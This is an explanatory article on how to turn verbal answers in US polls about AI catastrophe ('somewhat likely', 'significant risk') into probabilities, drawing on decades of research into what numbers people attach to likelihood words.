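# Converting verbal likelihood answers about AI catastrophe into numbers

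## What do polls on AI catastrophe ask, and what do their percentages mean?

Pollsters usually ask the public about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) in words. Respondents read a prediction, such as "AI will destroy humanity", and pick an answer such as "somewhat likely" or "not very likely". The pollster then publishes the percentage who picked each answer. Experts and forecasters tend to give a probability instead, such as a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A poll result of 50% can't be compared directly with that 5%, because the first is the share of people who chose an answer and the second is an estimate of how likely an event is. Comparing them requires working out what probabilities the respondents had in mind when they chose their answers.

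A *likelihood phrase* is a word or phrase for how probable something is, such as "unlikely" or "a real possibility". A *verbal scale* is a fixed set of these phrases from which a respondent picks one. The *share* is the percentage of respondents who picked a given answer. A *probability estimate* is one person's judgment, from 0 to 100%, of the chance that an event will happen.

### Questions about likelihood

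In April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. For AI, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely, and 10% chose "impossible". AI ranked well below nuclear weapons (70% at least somewhat likely), world war (67%) and an act of God (62%). Alien invasion ranked last, but 25% still rated it at least somewhat likely, so respondents may not have taken "somewhat likely" to mean "more likely than not".

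The question about AI set no *time horizon*, meaning the period within which the event would have to happen, so a respondent who called extinction by AI "likely" may have been thinking of 2035 or of the year 3000. Answers to another question in the same poll depended heavily on the period. When YouGov asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, 18% said it was at least somewhat likely within the next decade, and 51% said so for the next thousand years. The probability cannot fall as the period gets longer, because an event that happens within ten years also happens within a thousand.

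Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults a similar question between October 23 and 27, 2025. The poll listed five predictions about AI and asked how likely each was to "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely, 34% somewhat likely, 32% not very likely and 14% not likely at all. The published total for the two "likely" answers is 53% rather than 54% because of rounding. The question did not define "destroy", so some respondents may have pictured everyone dying and others a collapse with survivors.

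The polls' figures for belief in AI doom rose from 44% to 53% in two and a half years, but the two questions differ too much to tell whether belief itself rose. Only the 2023 scale included "impossible" as an option. The 2025 results also have no "not sure" column for this question, and the four answers account for everyone. Elsewhere in the same survey, 13% were not sure whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. Unsure people like these had to choose a likelihood, and some presumably chose "somewhat likely".

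The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters, surveyed between May 29 and June 3, said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, about half the Yahoo/YouGov share. Registered voters are a narrower group than adults, and "go extinct" is a more specific outcome than "destroy humanity". The article gives the 27% as a single figure without the answer scale, and a scale with no "somewhat likely" option could produce much of the gap by itself. The headline also weakens the finding by replacing "likely" with "could", since many people who think extinction is improbable would agree that it could happen.

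### Questions about the size of a risk

In September 2026 Politico published a poll on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from September 13 to 15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the total of 63% up to "about two-thirds". According to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Russian state media, 15% thought the risk existed but was not large, and 7% denied that there was one. The remaining 15% or so gave no answer.

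Press accounts of this poll disagree in ways that affect how its answers convert into numbers. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, combines the bottom two answers into 22% who saw a "very small to no risk". A person who puts the chance at 5% might call it "small" but not "very small".

The top answer is even less clear. Landymore reports that 17% are "almost certain" that AI *could* wipe everyone out, while 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 reports that they think the risk will almost certainly come to pass. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 3% can be almost certain that AI could cause it, so only the second reading justifies placing these respondents near 100%. Anyone using the Politico figures in a calculation has to choose a reading and should state which one.

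"Almost certain" describes likelihood, but the answers in the middle of the scale, "significant" and "moderate", describe the size of a risk, which people judge partly by how bad the outcome would be. A sensible person would ignore a 2% chance of rain but wouldn't board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could reasonably call that risk significant, and so could someone who thinks the chance is 60%. Landymore's article reports that two thirds of the public see at least a "moderate" *chance* of destruction, but the respondents were rating the size of a risk.

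### Questions about concern

Other polls ask how people feel about the possibility. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% is the largest of the headline figures and the least informative about probability, because "could potentially threaten" is compatible with nearly any chance above zero. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, since respondents may be reporting how worried they are given the odds or how terrible they would find the outcome. A parent who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction in their child's lifetime may be very concerned, while someone who expects extinction in a few thousand years may not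 be concerned at all.

In April 2023, YouGov asked people how likely they thought various causes were to bring about human extinction, and how concerned they were about each. For AI, 44% called extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. The match looks like a coincidence, because the two figures differed more for other causes. For an act of God, they were 62% for likelihood and 42% for concern, and for a global inability to have children, 36% and 31%.

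The concern results also break a basic rule of probability. Early in the poll, before any cause was mentioned, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Extinction by nuclear weapons can't be more probable than extinction overall, so if concern tracked probability, the first figure should have been at least as high as the second. YouGov gives this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it.

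Concern is still worth measuring, and it seems quite stable. In an earlier YouGov poll that month, of 20,810 adults, 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". When YouGov then changed the order of the questions and added the other threats, the figures were 18% and 28%. Concern can also reveal shifts between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that from 2023 to 2026 the concerned share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The concern question cannot show whether liberals came to think extinction more probable or started to worry more about a probability that had not changed.

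People can also be concerned about an outcome without making it a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

| Poll | Dates | Respondents | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | Likelihood that AI ends humanity, no time limit | 44% at least somewhat likely, 10% impossible |
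| Yahoo/YouGov | October 23–27, 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity "at some point in the future" | 20% very likely, 34% somewhat, 32% not very, 14% not at all |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, as reported in the press | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Size of the risk that AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
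| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |

Only the polls in the first three rows ask for a probability in words, so their answers are best suited to conversion into numbers. Converting the Politico answers requires an extra assumption about how people combine probability with severity. The Quinnipiac answers are probably not worth converting.

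### Why a share is not the probability of the event

The share of respondents who gave an answer is also the probability that a respondent drawn at random gave it. Landymore's statement that Harris voters were "70 percent likely" to see at least a moderate risk is correct in that sense, but a hurried reader will take 70 percent as the probability of catastrophe. The margin of error is open to a similar misreading. The ±3.1 points in the Yahoo/YouGov poll describe how far the share might be off because the pollster interviewed a sample and not the whole country, and have no bearing on how uncertain anyone is about AI.

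Suppose 100 people answer a poll, and 53 say "likely" and 47 say "unlikely". Here are three invented groups that would all produce this result. The mean is the average of the 100 probability estimates. The *median estimate* has half of the group's estimates above it and half below.

| | The 53 who say "likely" think the chance is | The 47 who say "unlikely" think it is | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
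| Group A | 90% | 10% | 52.4% | 90% |
| Group B | 55% | 1% | 29.6% | 55% |
| Group C | 20% | 1% | 11.1% | 20% |

In group A, the mean is close to the share only by coincidence. Group C's members can call a 20% chance "likely", odd as that may seem, because no poll specifies where "likely" begins. What numbers people actually attach to these words is an empirical question.

Even if everyone says "likely" only for chances above 50% and "unlikely" only for chances below 50%, the mean could be anywhere between about 26.5% and about 76.5%. It would be near the low end if the 53 people who say "likely" are barely above 50% and the 47 who say "unlikely" are at zero, and near the high end if the 53 are certain and the 47 are barely below 50%. The median must be above 50% under this rule, but a few changed answers can move it a long way. If four people in group A switch from 90% to 10%, the share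 saying "likely" drops from 53% to 49% and the median falls from 90% to 10%.

The Yahoo/YouGov results are direct evidence that respondents do not follow the strict rule. In the same list of predictions, 61% called it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% called it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can no longer control it. It is hard to see how both could come true, but these shares imply that at least 24% of respondents called both likely. If the percentages were probabilities instead, they would total 124% for two outcomes that nearly exclude each other.

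Oddly, 53% said AI would likely destroy humanity, but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. At least 6% of the sample therefore thought AI would likely destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

These respondents may not be contradicting themselves. If "somewhat likely" means something like a 30% chance to them, they can consistently apply it to two incompatible outcomes, and they can think that AI might destroy humanity while expecting good and bad to balance overall. Less charitably, some may have clicked through a long survey and agreed with whatever came up. This one had more than 70 questions, including several about Halloween candy. Each explanation is probably true of some respondents, but we can't tell how many from the published percentages.

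### The same slip in a survey of experts

Researchers, like journalists, sometimes confuse shares with probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025, regularly collects predictions about AI from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. One early question described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. According to the first report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

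LEAP had instead asked its panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. Each answer is therefore a predicted share of panelists. LEAP planned to have the panel judge because the three scenarios are described too loosely to measure which one has occurred.

In November 2025, readers pointed out that a predicted share does not reveal a probability. They gave the example of an election, where a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning if the polling is good. The same problem affects the LEAP question. One panelist may feel sure that opinion in 2030 will be split and that 23% of colleagues will pick the rapid scenario. Another may think there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every colleague picks it, and that otherwise none will. Both could answer 23%, but the first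 thinks the rapid scenario has practically no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it a 23% chance.

Readers also objected that the report had dropped the words "best match". A scenario can be the closest of three options without its details coming true, so even an actual probability that it is the best match would overstate the chance of it happening as described.

The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage. It kept the 23% figure but now describes it as the average expert's forecast of the share of panelists who will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

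## What numbers do people attach to likelihood words?

Since the 1960s, researchers have given people likelihood phrases and asked what percentage each one stands for. The typical answers are fairly stable, at around 70% to 75% for "likely" and around 20% for "unlikely". Individual answers vary a lot, and for some phrases the typical value is close to useless as a result. There is much less evidence about the exact labels pollsters use, such as "somewhat likely", than about the plain words.

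### Kent and the NATO officers

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies issued an estimate concluding that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, helped run the CIA office responsible for the estimate. He recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after it was issued, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

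Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. He found this even more worrying than the chairman's misreading, because the board had been issuing estimates for five months and its members might have been agreeing on sentences without agreeing on what was going to happen.

Kent and a fellow board member, Max Foster, first tried to assign odds to 11 phrases, but soon decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and defined only five levels. "Almost certain" meant about 93% (±6 points), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10), and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5). The ranges leave a gap between 12% and 20%, so an analyst who thought the chance was 15% had no phrase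 for it.

Kent listed "likely" as a synonym for "probable" and "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", although elsewhere in the article he explained "unlikely" as about one chance in four. He gave "possible" no number. He told analysts to save it for important events that they could neither rule out nor put odds on, and never to add an adjective to it, as in "serious possibility".

Kent proposed his ranges as a guide to how analysts should write, and had not measured how readers understood the words. The next article in the same journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey showing general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

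NATO intelligence analysts later ran a more systematic test, which Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977), in *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, describe. Twenty-three officers, ranking from squadron leader to lieutenant general, read a series of sentences that were identical except for the likelihood phrase. One was "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The officers wrote down the probability they would infer if they met each sentence in an intelligence article. Most of them read "better than even" in much the same way, but for the phrases in general their answers varied enormously. The officers knew Kent's scale and clearly weren't using it. Barclay and colleagues published the answers as dots on a chart, so there are no exact figures to quote. (Later accounts sometimes credit Kent himself with this exercise.)

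The handbook also describes an intelligence analyst who had written that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week". He and a colleague who had helped him prepare the statement believed they agreed, but when asked for a number, he said 30% and the colleague said 80%.

In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), 123 people, mostly undergraduates, gave numbers for the phrases from the NATO exercise. Their median for "likely" was 70%, within Kent's range of 63% to 87%. Their median for "unlikely" was 20%, the bottom of his range of 20% to 40%, and for "improbable", which he treated as a synonym, it was 10%. Kent had warned in a footnote that if an analyst describes a 30% chance of something important as "unlikely", readers will probably take a more negative message from it than the analyst intended.

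### Larger surveys and combined studies

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to put a number on each of 41 words and phrases. The answers were reasonably consistent, except that the numbers for opposite phrases were not symmetric around 50%, a pattern that also appears in later data.

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average numerical values of 52 expressions from 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The studies differed in their instructions, question formats and contexts, but for most expressions the averages were similar. Mosteller and Youtz thought that people might be able to agree on a standard code for these expressions. They singled out "possible" as an exception because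 it meant distinctly different things to different people.

Groups can have similar averages for a word even when the people in them disagree about what it means. Suppose half of each group reads "likely" as 55% and the other half reads it as 85%. Both groups average 70%, though nobody in either group thinks "likely" means 70%.

A more recent meta-analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022), found less agreement, even between studies' averages. It statistically pooled the results of 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, each with between 11 and 683 participants, to produce an average for each of 35 phrases. For 29 of the phrases, the studies' averages differed by more than chance would explain.

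This finding need not contradict Mosteller and Youtz, because a difference between studies can be too large for chance and still be small. The median study had 70 participants. If their answers spread as widely as they usually do for "unlikely", the study's average is accurate to within 2 or 3 points. A gap of 6 points between two such studies is therefore probably real, but it may not matter much to someone converting a poll. Disagreement within each study is a bigger problem. Vogel and colleagues point to Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz's *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), where estimates for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. The pooled studies are also a weak guide to the general public, since about half used students and only one asked patients.

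*If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018) reports a survey of about 1,700 people that went beyond universities and intelligence agencies. According to Collins's *Words of estimative probability*, 90% of the answers for "likely" fell between 55% and 90%. For "real possibility", 90% fell between 20% and 80%, the same range Kent found among his colleagues for "serious possibility". Even for "always", answers ranged from 90% to 100%.

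The largest open dataset comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. Participants first picked the phrase that conveyed a higher probability in each of ten pairs, then gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order (Kucharski 2026, *CAPphrase*). More than 5,000 volunteers took part, and most of those who gave their country lived in the UK or the US. The participants were also highly educated, according to Thimons (2026, *Tidy Tuesday*), who calculated summary statistics for 5,174 of them. People who seek out a quiz about probability words have presumably thought about them more than most, so answers from ordinary poll respondents probably vary more widely.

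### Typical values for six phrases

The table below gives the mean, median and middle 80% (10th to 90th percentile) of the answers in Kucharski's data, as calculated by Thimons. Kucharski tested "highly" where the table has "very", and "realistic possibility" where it has "a real possibility". He did not test "possible", so its value comes from Mosteller and Youtz's averages, as reported in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026).

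| Phrase | Mean | Median | Middle 80% of answers | Other studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely (as "highly unlikely") | 9.2% | 5% | 1–20% | Illinois, "highly unlikely": median 5%, middle half 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 19.0% | 20% | 5–30% | Illinois: median 20%, middle half 10–30% |
| Possible | – | – | – | Mosteller and Youtz: mean about 37%, with answers clustering near 0% and near 50% |
| A real possibility (as "realistic possibility") | 57.0% | 60% | 25–80% | Mauboussins, "real possibility": middle 90%, 20–80% |
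| Likely | 72.6% | 75% | 60–85% | Illinois: median 70%, middle half 65–75%; Mauboussins: middle 90%, 55–90% |
| Very likely (as "highly likely") | 85.3% | 90% | 75–95% | Illinois, "highly likely": median 90%, middle half 80–95% |

The ranges in the last column cover different proportions of the answers, so their widths aren't comparable. For "likely", the range in the Illinois survey is 10 points wide and covers half of the participants, while the range in the Mauboussins' survey is 35 points wide and covers nine-tenths.

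The choice between mean and median matters little for "unlikely" but a lot for "very unlikely", where the mean is almost twice the median. Nobody can answer below 0%, so stray answers near the bottom of the scale pull the mean upward but have little effect on the median. If 95 people read "impossible" as 0% and five misread the question and answer 100%, the mean is 5% and the median is 0%. A similar effect may explain why Vogel and colleagues report an average of 7% for "impossible", while Mosteller and Youtz report 1%.

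Some people seem to misread the phrases. Kucharski says some may read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely", which is one reason he drops any answer more than four standard deviations from the phrase's mean in his own analysis (the standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean). Thimons's figures include the answers he drops.

Converting "very unlikely" answers about AI catastrophe to 9% therefore gives nearly double the result of converting them to 5%, using the same poll. Both numbers are defensible. The median better reflects what a typical person means by the phrase, but the mean is the right number for calculating a group's average probability, if the extreme answers are genuine.

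### People agree on the order more than on the numbers

Different groups tend to rank phrases in the same order. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller collected percentages for 12 expressions about whether a patient would have a given symptom. Physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same medians. An earlier study by other researchers included seven of the expressions, and its averages were in the same order, though the numbers differed.

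Individuals agree on the order too, if the phrases are far enough apart. In Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, nobody who compared "almost no chance" with "will happen" thought the first phrase was more probable. Participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more probable, and both have a median of 40%. "Likely" and "probable" are also nearly interchangeable. Both have a median of 75% in Kucharski's data and 70% in the Illinois survey, and Reagan and colleagues found that expressions built on the two words meant the same thing.

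This agreement makes it safe to assume that a poll respondent means a higher probability by "very likely" than by "likely", but not that everyone who says "likely" has a higher probability in mind than everyone who uses a weaker phrase. In Kucharski's data, about a tenth of participants put "likely" at 60% or lower, and about a tenth put "might happen" at 60% or higher. One person from each group could believe the same thing about AI and describe it in different words.

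### "Possible" and "a real possibility" spread the most

"Realistic possibility" has the widest spread of answers among Kucharski's 19 phrases, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points, about twice that of "likely" (10.3). The next widest are "could happen", "might happen" and "may happen", at 17 to 18 points each. "About even" has the narrowest spread, at 3.7 points, since nearly everyone answers 50%.

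"Possible" has two ordinary meanings. In the strict sense, it covers anything with a chance above zero, including a three-legged horse winning a race (Kent's example). In everyday speech, it often suggests a decent chance. Petridis and colleagues describe people as splitting between readings near 0% and readings near 50%. The mean of about 37% falls between the two groups and is close to few people's actual reading. Adding "real" or "serious" rules out the strict sense but doesn't specify how much higher the chance is.

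Poll questions and headlines about AI use "could" at least as often as "possible". The middle 80% of Kucharski's participants assigned "could happen" a probability between 15% and 60%. Some readers of The Argument's headline, in which AI "could" end humanity, therefore probably took it to mean a substantial chance of extinction.

### Opposites are not mirror images

The numbers people give for opposite expressions often add up to less than 100%. Lichtenstein and Newman's participants put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, for a total of 90%. In the averages that Petridis and colleagues take from Mosteller and Youtz, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, "probable" and "improbable" to 84%, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" to 93%. In Kucharski's data, the means for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 92%. Reagan and colleagues describe the same pattern, with positive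 expressions closer to 50% than their negatives, except for expressions that use the word "chance".

Mosteller and Youtz offer a simple approximate rule for this. Adding "very" to a phrase halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale. A negative such as "un-" also halves the distance, but measures it from the opposite end. If "likely" means *L* percent, the rule gives:

- "very likely" = 100 − (100 − *L*)/2
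- "unlikely" = (100 − *L*)/2
- "very unlikely" = (100 − *L*)/4

With *L* at 70, "very likely" is 85%, "unlikely" is 15% and "very unlikely" is 7.5%. "Likely" and "unlikely" then add up to 85%, exactly as in Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The rule also fits part of the data Kucharski collected more than 30 years later well. From his mean of 72.6% for "likely", it predicts 86.3% for "very likely", and his participants gave "highly likely" 85.3%. From his 19.0% for "unlikely", it predicts 9.5% for "very unlikely", and they gave "highly unlikely" 9.2%. It is less accurate for negation, predicting 13.7% for "unlikely" from his mean for "likely", about 5 points too low.

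Because of this asymmetry, the converted number could depend on whether a poll asks about extinction or survival. If one respondent calls human extinction from AI "unlikely" and another calls human survival "likely", they sound equally optimistic. But using Kucharski's means, the first answer converts to a 19% chance of extinction and the second to about 27%. For the same reason, it's a mistake to fill in a missing value for a negative phrase by subtracting its positive counterpart's value from 100.

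### How much is known about the labels that polls use?

The answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll were "very likely", "somewhat likely", "not very likely" and "not likely at all". Only "very likely" is among the 35 phrases in Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis, which drew on eight measurements of it. The meta-analysis included every phrase that at least four of its studies had tested, so each of the other three answers was tested by at most three. Those three answers are also missing from Kucharski's 19 phrases and the NATO list.

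Vogel and colleagues may have missed relevant research, including any by polling companies, because they searched only for the term "verbal probabilities" and left out book chapters and unpublished work. Still, there seems to be little evidence on these labels, and they account for most of the answers in the polls. When Yahoo/YouGov asked whether AI will destroy humanity, 80% of respondents chose one of the three labels that the meta-analysis does not cover.

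"Somewhat" presumably weakens "likely", so "somewhat likely" should usually mean less than the 70% to 75% that people give "likely" on its own, but how much less is a guess. The halving rule doesn't help with "not very likely". Applied to "very likely" at 85%, it gives 7.5%, the same as for "very unlikely", but "not very likely" sounds considerably milder to most English speakers.

Polls also differ from the studies, which mostly asked people to put a number on a phrase. A poll respondent starts with a belief, however vague, and looks for the closest label. Reagan and colleagues tested both directions and got highly consistent results, but their participants could judge each expression separately. The four-point poll scale has no middle option, so someone who thinks the chance is 50% has to round up to "somewhat likely" or down to "not very likely". Each label may therefore cover a wider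 range of probabilities than it would in isolation. That would fit the Yahoo/YouGov respondents who applied "likely" to two predictions that can hardly both come true.

The data are weakest for very small probabilities, where many estimates of extinction risk lie. More than half of the numbers in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in a 5, while one participant in five rounded every answer. The quiz phrase closest to "not at all likely" is perhaps "almost no chance", for which the median answer was 2% and the middle 80% of answers ranged from 1% to 10%. Figures this coarse cannot show whether a respondent who says that AI is "not at all likely" to destroy humanity puts the chance at 2% or at one in a million.

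## Why do two people mean different numbers by the same word?

In Kucharski's quiz, the middle 80% of participants put "likely" between 60% and 85%. This spread could arise because people place the word differently, so that one person means 60% by it and another means 85%. It could also arise because the word is vague for each of them, so that most people would accept anything from 60% to 85% and chose one number only because they had to. Both seem to happen. A pollster could ask each respondent where they place a word, but the word would still be vague for that respondent.

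### How much is vagueness and how much is disagreement?

The simplest way to measure a phrase's vagueness is to ask people for the lowest and highest probability it could stand for. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues did this with ten phrases in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (1986). *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) reports that the typical person's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and "almost impossible", and more than 50 points wide for "possible".

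Their review also describes a 1988 experiment by Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten that lets us directly compare vagueness and disagreement. Participants saw spinners (discs divided into two colors) and repeatedly described the chance of landing on one color. In about half of the cases, the probabilities one person described with the same phrase varied more than the phrase's meaning did between people.

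Three studies cited in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty* (Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten, 1989) seem to point the opposite way. In them, individuals were fairly consistent in the numbers they gave to phrases but differed greatly from each other.

The findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Someone asked what "likely" means can answer 75% every time because that is the best example, and still use the word for 60% or 90%. Poll respondents choose a word, as the people looking at spinners did, so their answers are probably vaguer than studies that ask for a number suggest.

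Individuals are quite consistent in how they order phrases. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues had 20 people compare seven words in pairs, in two sessions about nine days apart. The average rank correlation was 0.905 between a person's two orderings and 0.80 to 0.83 between different people's. Seven words make 21 pairs, and swapping one pair lowers this measure from 1 to 0.905. So on average, a person's two orderings differed on about one pair, while different people's orderings differed on about two. The list included both "likely" and "probable", so one swapped pair is not a serious inconsistency. But the researchers had replaced four participants who were too inconsistent in the first session, so the general public is probably less consistent than this.

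Some of the disagreement may come from two different senses of "likely". *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) found in six studies with 2,228 participants that people call the most probable outcome "likely" even when its probability is low. In one study, participants saw a bell-shaped curve of possible costs for a Norwegian road. Some gave a range for the "likely" costs and others for the "most likely" costs. Both ranges averaged about £45 million wide, although the "likely" range would have had to cover most of the curve if "likely" meant a probability of at least 60%, while the "most likely" range could have been very narrow.

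Someone who divides the future of AI into five scenarios might call human extinction "likely" at 30% because no other scenario has a better chance, while someone who considers only extinction or survival would call the same 30% "unlikely". Polls use yes-or-no questions, which should encourage respondents to reserve "likely" for chances above 50%, but some may still compare several scenarios.

People also read a phrase differently depending on whether they chose it. Wallsten and Budescu describe two studies in which people who received a phrase gave it a value closer to 50% than the person who chose it had intended. A poll respondent who ticks "very unlikely" may therefore mean a probability below the 5% to 9% that people assign when asked to interpret the phrase.

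### How researchers draw a curve for a word

A single number can't show how vague a phrase is, so psychologists use a *membership function*, a curve showing how well one person thinks a phrase fits each probability from 0 to 100%. The curve's height ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a perfect example).

The height of a person's curve at a given probability shows how well they think the phrase describes that probability. If someone's curve for "unlikely" has a height of 0.5 at 20%, that person thinks "unlikely" describes a 20% chance moderately well. Several probabilities can fit a phrase perfectly, and the heights don't have to add up to 1 because they aren't probabilities.

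Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and indirect scaling of membership functions of probability phrases*, drew such curves for 20 graduate students. Their simpler method had four steps:

1. A screen shows a phrase, such as "unlikely", above a spinner with a red and a yellow sector.
2. The participant moves an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase describes the chance of landing on yellow. The far left means "not at all" and the far right means "very well".
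3. The participant does the same for other spinners. For "unlikely", the yellow sectors covered 5%, 14%, 23%, 32%, 41% and 50% of the disc, and each appeared twice.
4. The researchers average the two arrow positions for each spinner, rescale them so that the highest is 1, and plot the six points.

The researchers used spinners instead of numbers. People judge the proportions accurately, so a sector covering 14% of the spinner means the same thing to everyone, even if the word "unlikely" does not.

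In the other method, participants saw two spinners and moved an arrow toward the one that the phrase described better. The resulting curves had much the same shapes but were often lower, which makes the phrases look less vague. These curves also agreed slightly better with how participants ranked the spinners in a separate task. The measured vagueness of a word therefore depends partly on how researchers ask about it.

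The students repeated everything a day or two later, and the correlation between their two sets of results averaged 0.86 under both methods. Different people's curves for the same phrase differed substantially. Rapoport and colleagues considered it meaningless to average them, because each curve describes one person's understanding. Some later researchers have averaged such curves anyway to get one for a group. This is convenient for converting polls, but it hides the distinction between vagueness and disagreement, because averaging two narrow curves in different places can produce the same broad curve as averaging two broad ones in the same place.

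There are several ways to read a number off a curve. The peak is the probability that the phrase fits best. The range is the set of probabilities where the height is above zero, or above some threshold such as 0.5. There is also a weighted average, in which each probability *p* counts in proportion to its height *μ(p)*:

average = sum of *p* × *μ(p)* ÷ sum of *μ(p)*

### Two people and the word "unlikely"

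Suppose two people, Ruth and Omar, answer a poll about AI catastrophe. The table shows the heights of their curves for two of the answers.

| Probability | Ruth, "very unlikely" | Ruth, "unlikely" | Omar, "very unlikely" | Omar, "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
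| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Ruth's curve for "unlikely" peaks at 10% and Omar's at 30%. With straight lines between the points, Ruth's curve is above 0.5 from about 4% to 25%, and Omar's from 14% to 42%. The weighted averages are 16% for Ruth and 28% for Omar. Ruth's average is well above her peak because her curve has a long tail on the right. Even an analyst who has her complete curve could therefore convert her answer to either 10% or 16%.

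We assume each of them ticks the answer whose curve is higher at the probability they believe is right. If Ruth thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% and Omar thinks it is 30%, both tick "unlikely". If both think it is 10%, Ruth ticks "unlikely" and Omar ticks "very unlikely".

A person's *cut-point* is the probability where the two curves cross and they switch answers. It is 5% for Ruth and 15% for Omar, so they answer differently whenever they share an estimate between those values. If Ruth thinks the chance is 6% and Omar thinks it is 14%, she ticks "unlikely" and he ticks "very unlikely", so the poll makes her look more worried even though his estimate is more than twice hers.

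Real curves differ in shape as well as position. According to Wallsten and Budescu, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" in one study had a single peak, like Ruth's and Omar's, while 25% fell steadily from the lowest probabilities. For people with a falling curve, the best example of an "unlikely" event is one that almost never happens. People whose curve peaks at 10% or 30% would consider a one-in-a-million event a poor example and want a stronger phrase for it.

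This difference could matter a lot for estimates of extinction risk, many of which are very small. However, some of the falling curves may be artifacts. Wallsten and Budescu note that a curve can look as if it never turns down when the experimenters didn't test probabilities close enough to zero, and the smallest sector that Rapoport and colleagues used was 5%.

### Personal vocabularies

People use very different words for probabilities when they can choose their own. In the 1988 spinner experiment, 20 participants came up with 111 phrases to describe 11 probabilities.

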